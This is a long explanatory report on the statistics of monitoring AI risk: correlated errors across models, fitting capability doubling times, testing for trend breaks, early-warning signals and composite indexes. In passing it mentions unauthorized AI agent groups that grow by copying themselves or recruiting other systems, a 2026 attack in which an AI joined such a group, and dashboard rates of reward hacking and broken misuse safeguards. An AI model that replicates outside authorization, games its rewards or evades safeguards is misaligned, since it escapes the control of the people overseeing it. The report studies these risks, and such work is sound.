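1 / Σ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ*z*ᵢⱼ,

where the sum covers every pair, including each species paired with itself, and *z*ᵢⱼ runs from 0 for species with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. If every two of the hospitals' models had a similarity of 0.4, the effective number for shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would fall from 2.6 to 1.6. Market data can't supply the similarity, so researchers have to test the models.

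### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Suppose a bank uses two models to check its software, and each misses 10% of security flaws. If their mistakes are independent, both models miss 1% of flaws. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.4, both miss

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.046,

or 4.6% of flaws. The second model is still worth having, but it offers much less protection than the bank might think.

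Researchers call heavy reliance on the same or similar models "algorithmic monoculture," after the practice of planting a single crop. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalized the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because everyone who uses it makes the same mistakes.

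Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, calculated how many independent forecasters a group of correlated ones is worth:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is now the average correlation between two forecasters' errors. This is the same as the similarity formula when all shares are equal and every two members have similarity ρ. In their experiment, ten copies of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet against each other on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation was 0.70, so the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%), and increasing the group to 40 didn't help.

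Across four models from different developers, the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to give the kind of answer people prefer. In one family of 8-billion-parameter models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. These results come from small models and two-choice questions about common misconceptions, which may make the correlation look higher than it would be elsewhere.

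Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied far more models. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when the more accurate models came from different companies.

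They also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of this gap is reasonable, because a poor candidate for one firm will often be a poor candidate for another hiring for the same job.

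Random choice is a weak baseline for exam questions too. One wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and some questions are harder for everyone. Suppose two models each get 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model is wrong 40% of the time, so an analyst who ignored difficulty would expect both to be wrong on 16% of questions. The actual figure is 25%, even if the models have nothing in common:

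0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.25.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this objection to the two leaderboards. (Garg also co-wrote the earlier paper.) Once they allowed for each question's difficulty, the apparent correlation between models shrank substantially, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. They also proved that an analyst who allows for enough hidden differences between questions can explain away any amount of agreement.

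But correcting for difficulty can also hide real similarity. Analysts usually judge a question's difficulty by how many models get it wrong, so questions that expose a blind spot shared by all the models just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed uncorrelated, and the correlation appeared only as they added other companies' models. They concluded that they couldn't tell from the first leaderboard whether its models were too alike. On the second leaderboard, models fell into groups that matched their developers and families better than their skills, which is firmer evidence of a shared origin.

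The bank can estimate its risk without knowing why both models miss a flaw, since the flaw gets through either way, but the reason affects what the bank should do. If the models missed the flaw because they were trained similarly, a model with a different training history might catch it. If the flaw is hard for any model to find, the bank would do better to hire a human reviewer.

Faulty answer keys can also inflate the measured agreement between models' errors. Suppose 20 of a test's 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and two strong models give the right answer to all 20. Both models also get 10 other questions wrong, and they choose the same wrong answer on five of them. The test results will show 30 shared errors with the same answer on 25, or 83%, when the true figure is 50%. As with ordinary test scores, faulty questions distort the results more as models improve,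 so they could account for part of the higher agreement between more accurate models.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) applies a distinction from ecology to the problem of predicting which models will fail together. Functional diversity is the range of roles that species fill, and response diversity is how differently species in the same role react to a shock. For example, if two insects pollinate the same crop but only one suffers in a drought, the other still pollinates the crop.

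To compare 38 models, researchers collected about 190,000 answers to open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' answers became when compressed together instead of separately. Answers that share patterns compress better together. The researchers then corrected for simple differences in which characters the models used, and compared the results with the models' errors on ten other benchmarks. The average score for correlated failure, where 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, which is 48% lower. Similarity in the meaning of the answers made almost no difference (0.141 and 0.139).

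The result is promising for monitoring because obtaining it requires only a model's answers, not access to its parameters or training data. But the relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.22 after Tieman and Markou adjusted for capability and meaning. Their chance level accounts for tempting wrong answers but not fully for questions that are hard for every model, so the objection about difficulty still applies. They have not tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a combined system more reliable.

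Evidence from larger commercial models needs similar caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of the outcomes had probably leaked into the models' training data. Surprising events also push forecasters' errors in the same direction. If two good forecasters independently give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both overestimate by 0.7. The correlation between human experts' errors on the same questions would therefore be a better baseline than zero.

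These studies make it unsafe to assume that models from different companies fail independently, but they don't provide a similarity figure that a regulator could put into the formula. An agency could give the same private questions to the main models every year and publish how often the models fail on the same ones, with and without an adjustment for question difficulty. Jo and colleagues recommend reporting results under several reasonable baselines and including a varied set of models. The agency should also keep some older models in the set for reference.

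More diversity among AI models isn't always safer. If ten developers offer capable models and nine refuse to help with cyberattacks, an attacker can still use the tenth. Having more models makes hospitals as a group less vulnerable to a single fault, but it also gives attackers more chances to find weak safeguards. An agency should therefore track these two effects separately instead of grouping them as diversity.

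### What counts as an individual, a species, a birth or a habitat

Individual AI systems can be harder to tell apart than individual animals, because a company might run one model on thousands of chips or have one agent direct a hundred others. Crawley and Tanaka count active AI systems, not machines or processes, and treat a controller and its subagents as one unit if they act as one system.

Another way of counting would do no harm if everyone used it consistently. If each of the 16 units in the test had ten agents, a laboratory that counted agents would have tested 160, and the critical population would be about 4,630 agents instead of 463 units. But a company that ran 1,000 agents, which is only 100 units, would wrongly conclude that it had passed the threshold if it compared 1,000 with 463.

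Measuring diversity requires deciding what counts as a species, which is difficult. It could be a developer, a model, a version of a model, or a model with particular instructions and tools. If half the hospitals use one developer's model and the other shares are 30% and 20%, the effective number is 2.6. If that half is divided equally between two versions of the model, counting the versions separately raises the effective number to 3.9, but the hospitals are hardly any safer if both versions make the same mistakes. The similarity formula corrects for this. Identical versions have a similarity of 1, so the effective number returns to 2.6.

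Births are also harder to define. A trout inherits its genes from two other trout, but a new unit in Crawley and Tanaka's model may be a copy or an existing AI system that joins the group, as happened in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The model assumes that the mix of units stays the same as the population grows, but recruits might be more or less capable than the original members. If they were weaker, a threshold estimated from the original members would be too low.

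A developer can also update every copy of a model overnight, which has no equivalent in a wild population. An update could remove a shared fault from thousands of hospitals at once, or introduce one, so diversity figures from before a major update may be out of date the next day. A population of models that falls to zero can start again as long as someone has a copy, so a group that shrinks below the critical size and dies out may still be a danger.

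The habitat of an AI population could be the available computing hardware, or the set of tasks that people want done. Ecologists often assume that a habitat can support a limited number of animals, and that growth slows as the population approaches that limit. Crawley and Tanaka leave out this limit, which is reasonable for a small group but not for one that has used up most of the resources within its reach. Their model can help show when growth might begin, but not how large the population would become. People also keep building data centres, so even a good estimate of the limit would soon be out of date.

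Some researchers use the word ecosystem for models with no births or deaths. *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition* (Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey, 2022) adapts a model that physicists use for magnets. Humans and AI agents each hold one of two opinions and influence each other in pairs and groups of three. The model gives the average opinion for a chosen share of AI agents. With some settings, a tiny increase in that share makes the average opinion jump from one side to the other. Ecologists have tried to develop early-warning statistics for this kind of abrupt shift.

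This tipping point also depends on how strongly humans and AI agents influence each other, but not on whether the AI population is growing. Contucci and colleagues chose the strengths of these influences rather than measuring them. When they made all the three-way influences equal, changing the share of AI agents had no effect on the average opinion. An agency would need evidence of how much AI accounts on a social network change people's minds before treating the share of those accounts as a warning sign.

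## Telling a real change from noise

A series of measurements contains random error even when testers use the same method every quarter. When a reading is high, an agency has to decide whether the trend has changed or the reading was a fluke. This is especially hard with AI because most series are short and the quantities they track grow quickly.

### Fitting a doubling time

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals makes an ever steeper curve on an ordinary chart. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis is a doubling, it makes a straight line. Analysts therefore take the logarithm of each value and fit

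log₂ *h* = *a* + *t* / *D*,

where *h* is the model's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time), *t* is its release date in days, *a* sets the height of the line and *D* is the doubling time. The usual method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest total of squared distances from the points.

In January 2026, METR estimated time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an increase of 2.4 doublings. Anthropic released the models 273 days apart, so the doubling time between these two models was about 113 days.

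A trend line fitted to more models depends less on any single model, but the analyst has to choose its starting date. The table shows the doubling times METR published in January for three starting dates, and the horizon each would imply after one year, starting from 320 minutes.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Projected horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
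| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

The longest projection is almost five times the shortest. These doubling times predate the March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. If the last point on a two-year line fell by 20% and the first did not change, a doubling time of 88.6 days would become about 92, so the correction matters far less than the choice of window.

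METR gave a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the figure since 2023. It calculated this by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result on many sets of tasks drawn at random, with repeats, from the existing ones. The interval corresponds to a projection of 26 to 57 hours, which excludes both 19 and 93. It accounts for chance in which tasks were included in the test, but not for the choice of window. One of the measure's main authors warned in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

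A long window includes more models, but some may come from a period when progress was slower for reasons that no longer apply. A short window responds sooner to a change but leaves fewer models to estimate it from. METR's table gives no interval for its figure for the period since 2024. An analyst who tries several windows and reports only the steepest line can find an acceleration in almost any noisy series, so it is better to fix the window in advance or publish results for several, as METR did.

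The test itself also affects the result. For models since 2023, METR measured a doubling time of 165 days with the first edition of its test and 131 days with the second, although it used mostly the same models for both. A reader who saw only those two figures might have thought that progress had accelerated.

Fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes that growth is exponential. METR found that exponential growth described models released up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. It did not favour an S-shaped curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off, because there was no sign of levelling off. When data cover only the early part of such a curve, tiny differences can produce very different estimates of its ceiling, so the good fit so far is little help in predicting when growth will slow.

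### Dependence and statistical power

The standard formulas for a trend's uncertainty assume that each point's error is independent of the one before, which is rarely true of AI data. Successive models are tested on the same tasks, so an error in a task affects all their scores. Developers often build a new model from an old one. Charts also tend to show only models that set a record, and a lucky score stays the record until another model beats it.

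An error that is the same for every model doesn't distort the trend. If the test makes all models look 20% more capable than they are, the line is too high but its slope is right. Errors that last for a few readings and then fade do distort the trend, because a run of high readings looks like faster growth.

Suppose a testing institute measures the best model's horizon on hacking tasks every quarter. The horizon has long doubled every 8 months, which is 1.5 doublings a year, and it now starts to double every 4.7 months, or 2.55 a year. Each reading typically misses the true line by half a doubling. The standard error of the slope is

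*s* / √Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²,

where *s* is the typical miss, *t* is the time of each reading in years and *t̄* is the average of those times. With seven readings over 18 months, this is 0.5 / √1.75, or 0.38 doublings a year. The change the institute wants to detect is 1.05 doublings a year, nearly three times as large.

A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. If the institute accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, the test's power to detect a doubling of the horizon's growth rate is 38% after a year (five readings), 80% after 18 months and 98% after two years. After one year, the test would probably miss the change, so a report of "no significant acceleration" would be little evidence that growth hadn't sped up.

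These figures treat the errors as independent. If half of each quarter's error carries over into the next, the power after 18 months falls from 80% to 61%. An institute that ignored the carry-over would also have a false alarm rate of 11% instead of 5%. Measuring more often helps less than it seems to, because readings taken close together share more of their error. The pace of model releases also limits the number of useful readings, because retesting the same model adds no information about the next one.

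### Testing for a break

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. To test whether the index had started to rise faster, Epoch AI looked at 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had set a new record. It fitted the records with one straight line and with two straight lines that meet at a break date. Of 5,000 possible break dates, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

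A line that can bend will always fit at least as well as one that can't. Analysts correct for this with scores that penalize a model for each extra quantity it has to estimate, and lower scores are better. The bent line scored 43.6 on AIC, and the straight line scored 48.8. On BIC, which has a heavier penalty, they scored 47.0 and 50.4. Epoch AI translated the BIC scores into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the records were 5.7 times as probable under the bent line as under the straight one, which is moderate evidence for a bend. The straight line already accounted for about 94% of the variation, which left little for a bend to explain, and the bent line accounted for 97%.

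Searching through 5,000 dates also makes a break easier to find, because a random series will often seem to bend somewhere, and neither score fully allows for this. A stricter test would simulate thousands of series with no break, search each for its best break date, and count how often the bend looked as strong as the one in the actual data. Epoch AI did check how stable its result was by resampling the records 2,000 times. The bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%.

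The resampling also gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for how many times faster progress became, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, but OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, just after the interval ends. The estimated break may be too early because the two fitted lines had to meet, which prevents them from showing a sudden jump. A jump in September would therefore push the estimate to an earlier date.

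Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for jumps. It fitted eight curves to four measures of capability and judged each curve by how well it predicted data left out of the fit. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated this. This is a harder test than fitting past data, because a curve that fits noise will usually predict badly.

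On three of the measures (the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests), separate lines for reasoning models and other models described progress best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to write working machine-learning code without any tools. A single straight line fit its results best. This could mean progress on WeirdML did not accelerate, but Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models and noted that its statistical test had little power. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models to improve. The evidence that progress accelerated in those fields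 is good, but it doesn't show that AI improved faster at everything.

When Epoch AI used daily values, it tested the result by leaving out blocks of consecutive days instead of single days, because neighbouring days usually have the same record-holder and so are not independent. It also tried drawing a smooth line from one record to the next, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

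Another objection is that equal steps on the index may not represent equal increases in capability. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. If the distance between points depends on modelling assumptions, so does any acceleration measured in points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind the index, reports that the method can detect rapid accelerations, but these are accelerations on its own scale. The agreement with METR's horizons, which use a different scale, weakens this objection, though Fithian's analysis raised a similar doubt about the horizons. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that the index moved to a new statistical model in November 2026, so someone should now repeat the break test.

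### A new trend or a few exceptional models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks models' time horizons on a fixed set of hacking tasks. AISI defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The limit understates what models can do but keeps the results comparable.

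In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and the UK government published this figure when it announced AISI's first trends report. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At the first rate the horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year, and at the second 5.9-fold.

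At least part of this revision probably came from having more models or a different window, rather than from progress speeding up by that much over the winter. If both estimates had covered the period since late 2024, the horizon would have doubled 1.5 times in the first year or so and then 1.7 times in the next three months, or once every seven or eight weeks.

AISI checked whether the February figure depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the figure. But this check can't detect an error that all the models share, and only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more.

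Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether they were isolated exceptions or the start of a new trend. Later models can help settle this. Suppose the old trend predicts a horizon of 1 hour on a certain date, but two new models reach 4 hours. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the old trend would take another 9.4 months to reach 4 hours. The table compares the best models expected at that point under each explanation.

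| Explanation | Best new models after 9.4 months |
|---|---|
| Two exceptional models, with no change in the trend | About 4 hours |
| A one-off jump, then growth at the old rate | About 16 hours |
| A faster trend, doubling every 3 months | About 35 hours |

AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI could use its current tasks to identify the first outcome but not to tell the other two apart. Mythos Preview already solves all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solves five of them every time. AISI is building the harder tests it will need to estimate the new rate.

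Evidence from other sources can arrive sooner. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came from different developers, which makes it less likely that one company's training methods explain the result. AISI also tests models on two simulated attacks against small company networks. GPT-5.5 completed one of these simulations in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. That version was also the first model to complete the other simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. These results support the view that both models are unusually good at hacking, but two simulations without active defenders can't show how fast the ability is growing. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizon for software tasks doubled every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every 4 months with it, so the jump was much less visible in software tasks.

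An agency can also decide beforehand how far off the trend a model has to be before it counts as a real change. For each date, Epoch AI publishes a range that should contain the next record-setting model's score 90% of the time if the trend since September 2024 continues. When Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 points in June 2026, the trend predicted 162.0, with a range of 158.9 to 166.9. For a record at the end of December 2026, the range is 166.2 to 176.3. Since the trend rises 14 points a year, a model would have to be more than five months ahead of it to score above that range.

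If the trend holds, about one record in 20 should land above the range by chance. Two in a row would happen about once in 400 times if the models were independent, but the actual rate is higher because models share benchmarks and training methods. An agency that watches 20 series like this should expect a model above the range in one of them at almost any time.

The answer can also depend on which models are in the data. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and compared the company's progress with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, they were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval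 of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's data included models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could claim that progress jumped once, at Mythos, but otherwise kept the same pace, and that the internal models rule this out. If he is right, outsiders can't reliably tell a step from a faster trend until long after the developer can. They also can't check the result, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

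A total can grow faster each year even if each of its parts grows at a constant rate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at 10 times, and Anthropic's share was rising. If one company earns $9 billion and grows 3.5 times a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows 10 times a year, their combined revenue grows 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 times in the second and 6.6 times in the third. An agency should therefore check for a change in each developer's growth rate as well as in the total's.

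Even a real break in test scores may not show up in ordinary work. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart. Those data cover only one company over a few months, but they are a reason to check any break against records of actual use.

### Slow recovery as a warning

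All these tests look for a change that has already begun, but ecologists have tried to detect some changes before they happen. A clear lake can absorb pollution for years and then suddenly turn murky. While the lake is healthy, it recovers quickly from disturbances such as storms. As it nears the tipping point, each recovery takes longer. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in 2009 that this slowdown, called critical slowing down, could give early warning of sudden shifts in many kinds of systems.

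A simple model shows what to look for. Let *x*(*t*) be the distance of the lake from its normal state in week *t*. Each week a fraction *r* of that distance remains and a random shock is added:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *r* *x*(*t*) + noise.

After five weeks, 3% of a shock remains if *r* is 0.5, and 59% remains if *r* is 0.9. Successive readings are therefore more alike when *r* is higher, and the correlation between one reading and the next, called autocorrelation, equals *r*.

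The readings also spread out more, because old shocks have not faded when new ones arrive. If *V* is the variance of *x* and the noise has a variance of 1, then in the long run

*V* = *r*²*V* + 1, so *V* = 1 / (1 − *r*²).

This gives a variance of 1.33 when *r* is 0.5 and 5.26 when *r* is 0.9. The variance is about four times as high even though the shocks are no larger. A run of bigger storms would also raise the variance, so ecologists look for a rise in both statistics.

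In 2012, Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings objected to how researchers chose examples for testing the method. Researchers often used historical records of systems that had collapsed, but some systems collapse by chance, without first becoming less stable. Boettiger and Hastings simulated such systems and selected the runs that ended in collapse. The warning statistics tended to rise before those collapses, even though the systems had not become less stable.

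To learn how often a warning is false, researchers need records of systems that did not collapse as well as those that did. For example, anyone who studies only gamblers who went bankrupt at a fair game will find a losing streak before each bankruptcy. That doesn't show that a losing streak predicts bankruptcy, because many gamblers who had one later recovered.

John Drake replied in 2013 that collapses caused by chance also tend to follow a recognizable path, so the statistics might still warn of them. Boettiger and Hastings answered that a system starts to follow this path only when the collapse is already under way, which leaves little time to act. Their answer seems right for anyone who needs lead time, but it applies only to collapses caused by chance and leaves open whether the method works for systems that are gradually losing stability.

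An experiment can test that without selecting for collapse, because researchers choose the system before they know the outcome. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilize its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. This is much better evidence than a historical collapse, but it comes from one lake that scientists were pushing toward a shift.

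The method can also fail in systems that do collapse. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) notes that variance doesn't always rise before a tipping point and that some sudden shifts may give no warning. Slower recovery and higher variance can also precede a gradual change.

Even when the theory applies, detecting a rise in autocorrelation takes a lot of data. Suppose a system's autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and an analyst compares 50 readings from before the rise with 50 from after it. With a 5% false alarm rate, the analyst has about a one-in-three chance of detecting the rise. With 200 readings in each period, the chance is about 80%. At one reading a month, collecting the 100 readings for the smaller comparison takes more than eight years.

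### Which AI series could meet the assumptions

No published study seems to apply these statistics to AI monitoring data. Capability scores are a poor match because the method requires a system that fluctuates around a stable state, and the best model's score keeps rising. An analyst could subtract the trend and study what is left, but a badly fitted trend leaves long swings above and below the line, which look like high autocorrelation. Epoch AI's 17 records in four years are also far too few to estimate even roughly whether autocorrelation had changed. A new model is also a sudden push from outside, which may come without any slowdown beforehand.

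Incident counts are updated more often, but changes in reporting or in AI use can produce the warning signs without any loss of stability. If journalists start writing several follow-up stories about each AI failure, some counts will stay high for longer after a major event, which will raise their autocorrelation. The variance of a count usually rises with its average, so growing use of AI could increase the variance.

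The unauthorized groups of AI agents in Crawley and Tanaka's model have a tipping point, the critical population, but a smaller group can jump past it by chance in a single round. Boettiger and Hastings expected no useful warning of this kind of event.

The best candidates are services that people keep near a steady state and that face frequent shocks. Suppose the maintainers of a widely used program receive 100 reports of security flaws a week and can handle 120. If a new AI tool finds 200 extra flaws at once, the maintainers can clear the backlog in 10 weeks. If the normal flow then rises to 115 a week, clearing the same backlog would take 40 weeks. Once the flow passes 120, the backlog grows without limit. Weekly records over several years could supply enough readings, as long as the maintainers kept counting reports the same way.

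These maintainers can see the problem without autocorrelation by comparing the number of reports arriving with the number they can handle. A national agency usually can't see how much spare capacity each company has, but it could scan the same sample of servers every week and record how long companies take to install each critical update. If the typical delay rose from two weeks to five for updates of similar difficulty, the agency would have measured slower recovery directly. That would be easier to interpret than a rise in variance and would take far fewer readings to detect.

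## Combining measures into indexes, dashboards and forecasts

The five indicators in the cyberattack chain may move in different directions in the same quarter, but a minister who asks whether AI-enabled hacking is getting worse will still want an answer. Analysts can average the indicators into one number, known as a composite index, or show them side by side on a dashboard. They can also ask forecasters to weigh all the evidence and estimate the probability of serious harm.

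### Building a composite index

Indicators come in different units, so analysts first convert them to a common scale. One common method gives the lowest value on record a score of 0 and the highest a score of 100:

score = 100 × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

An index may rescale a measure so that its lowest recorded value scores 0 and its highest scores 100. If confirmed break-ins have ranged from 4 to 19 a quarter, a quarter with 10 scores 40. If a later quarter has 64, the earlier quarter's score drops to 10, although its count hasn't changed. Analysts can avoid this by fixing the end points in advance, but later values may then go above 100.

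Quantities that change by multiples need a logarithmic scale. Suppose the cost of solving a hacking task falls from $40 to $20, then $10, then $5. On an ordinary scale, the first halving makes up 57% of the total change and the last only 14%. On a logarithmic scale, each halving makes up a third.

Analysts then choose weights, which determine how much of one indicator makes up for a shortfall in another. Equal weights can give related indicators too much influence. For example, if three of five indicators are test scores that rise and fall together, testing accounts for 60% of the index. Grouping related indicators before weighting them helps, as does publishing how the results change under other reasonable weights.

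Leaving missing results out of an average can reward secrecy. Suppose a developer scores 80 out of 100 on each of three safeguard tests and withholds a score of 20 on the fourth. Its published results average 80, but all four average 65. Counting the missing result as zero gives 60, which is unfair to developers that haven't had time to run the test. Reporting a range of 60 to 85, which covers every possible score on the fourth test, is more honest than reporting either 80 or 60.

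The choice of average can reverse a ranking. Suppose an agency scores two developers from 0 to 100 on how well their safeguards resist misuse.

| Developer | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

A has the higher arithmetic mean, 50 to 45, but the lower geometric mean, 30 to 45, because √(90 × 10) is 30. The geometric mean is the better choice here because strong safeguards against biological misuse do nothing to stop a hacker. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010 for a similar reason, so that high income wouldn't fully make up for poor health or schooling.

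The geometric mean still allows some offsetting. If A raised its biological score to 100, its geometric mean would rise to about 32 even if its cyber safeguards didn't improve. For risks that can't offset one another, the agency should report the lowest score.

The geometric mean also depends on the direction of the scale. If 100 meant the most dangerous instead of the safest, A would look less dangerous than B, because a single low score pulls the mean down sharply. The agency would have to reverse the scale before averaging, or report the highest score instead.

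### A criticised index of wildlife

The conservation group WWF and the Zoological Society of London publish the Living Planet Index, which tracks thousands of vertebrate populations. The 2024 edition reported an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2020. The index is a geometric mean of changes in population size, so this doesn't mean that 73% of the animals have gone, as people often think. If one population falls from 100 animals to 10 and another grows from 100 to 190, there are still 200 animals, but the geometric mean falls by 56%.

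This choice makes sense because extra pigeons don't make up for lost eagles, but it also means a few collapses can dominate the result. If nine populations each grow by 5% and a tenth shrinks by 99%, the geometric mean falls by 34%. In 2020 Brian Leung and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of the populations accounted for the index's estimated global decline, which was then more than 50%. Without those populations, the trend was upward.

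Changing the weights has also had a large effect. In 2012 the index's publishers reported a decline of 28%. In 2014 they reported a decline of 52%, which was higher mostly because they had started to give more weight to regions and groups with many species.

The collapses are real, so none of this means that wildlife is doing well. But a government can't tell from the headline figure whether most populations are shrinking slowly or a few are collapsing, and the two need different responses. The publisher of an AI risk index could reduce this problem by also reporting how many indicators rose and fell, and what the index would be without the most extreme ones.

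### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Averaging works badly for AI benchmarks because few models take the same tests. Old models took tests that are now too easy to be useful, and developers rarely go back and run old models on new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Until Epoch AI changed its statistical model in November 2026, the expected score of a model on a benchmark was

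score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how quickly scores rise with capability. This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. But METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, whereas Epoch AI infers it from models' scores. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that come closest to reproducing all the scores at once.

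Suppose *a* is 0.1 for two benchmarks, and a model with a capability of 150 scores 73% on the older one and 27% on the newer one. The formula then puts their difficulties at 140 and 160. A second model that took only the newer benchmark and scored 50% has a capability of 160. Because the first model took both benchmarks, the second can be compared with models that took only the older one.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixed it by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The 20-point gap doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. On a benchmark whose slope *a* is 0.1, a gain of 10 points multiplies a model's odds of success by 2.7, and the effect is larger on benchmarks with steeper curves. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, the best models gain 10 points in about eight and a half months.

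Past values change because every new result can alter a benchmark's estimated difficulty. If more models take both tests and their results show that the newer one is only 15 points harder, its difficulty falls to 155. The second model's capability then falls from 160 to 155, although nobody has tested it again. As with METR's time horizons, comparisons should use values from the same edition.

The method also treats missing scores as missing by chance, but developers are more likely to publish flattering scores. And because it gives each model a single capability score, it can hide the abilities that matter most for misuse. If two of 40 benchmarks test hacking, a model that is exceptionally good at hacking and ordinary at everything else will get an ordinary score. The index is a good way to follow general progress in AI, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

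### Keeping the measures apart

A dashboard avoids most of these choices by leaving the results separate. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public dashboard of safety tests. By December 2026, it had reports on 78 models, with 17 benchmarks and nine risk areas. The table shows its results for three models it added in November.

| Model | Chemical misuse safeguards broken | Biological misuse safeguards broken | Reward hacking |
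|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |

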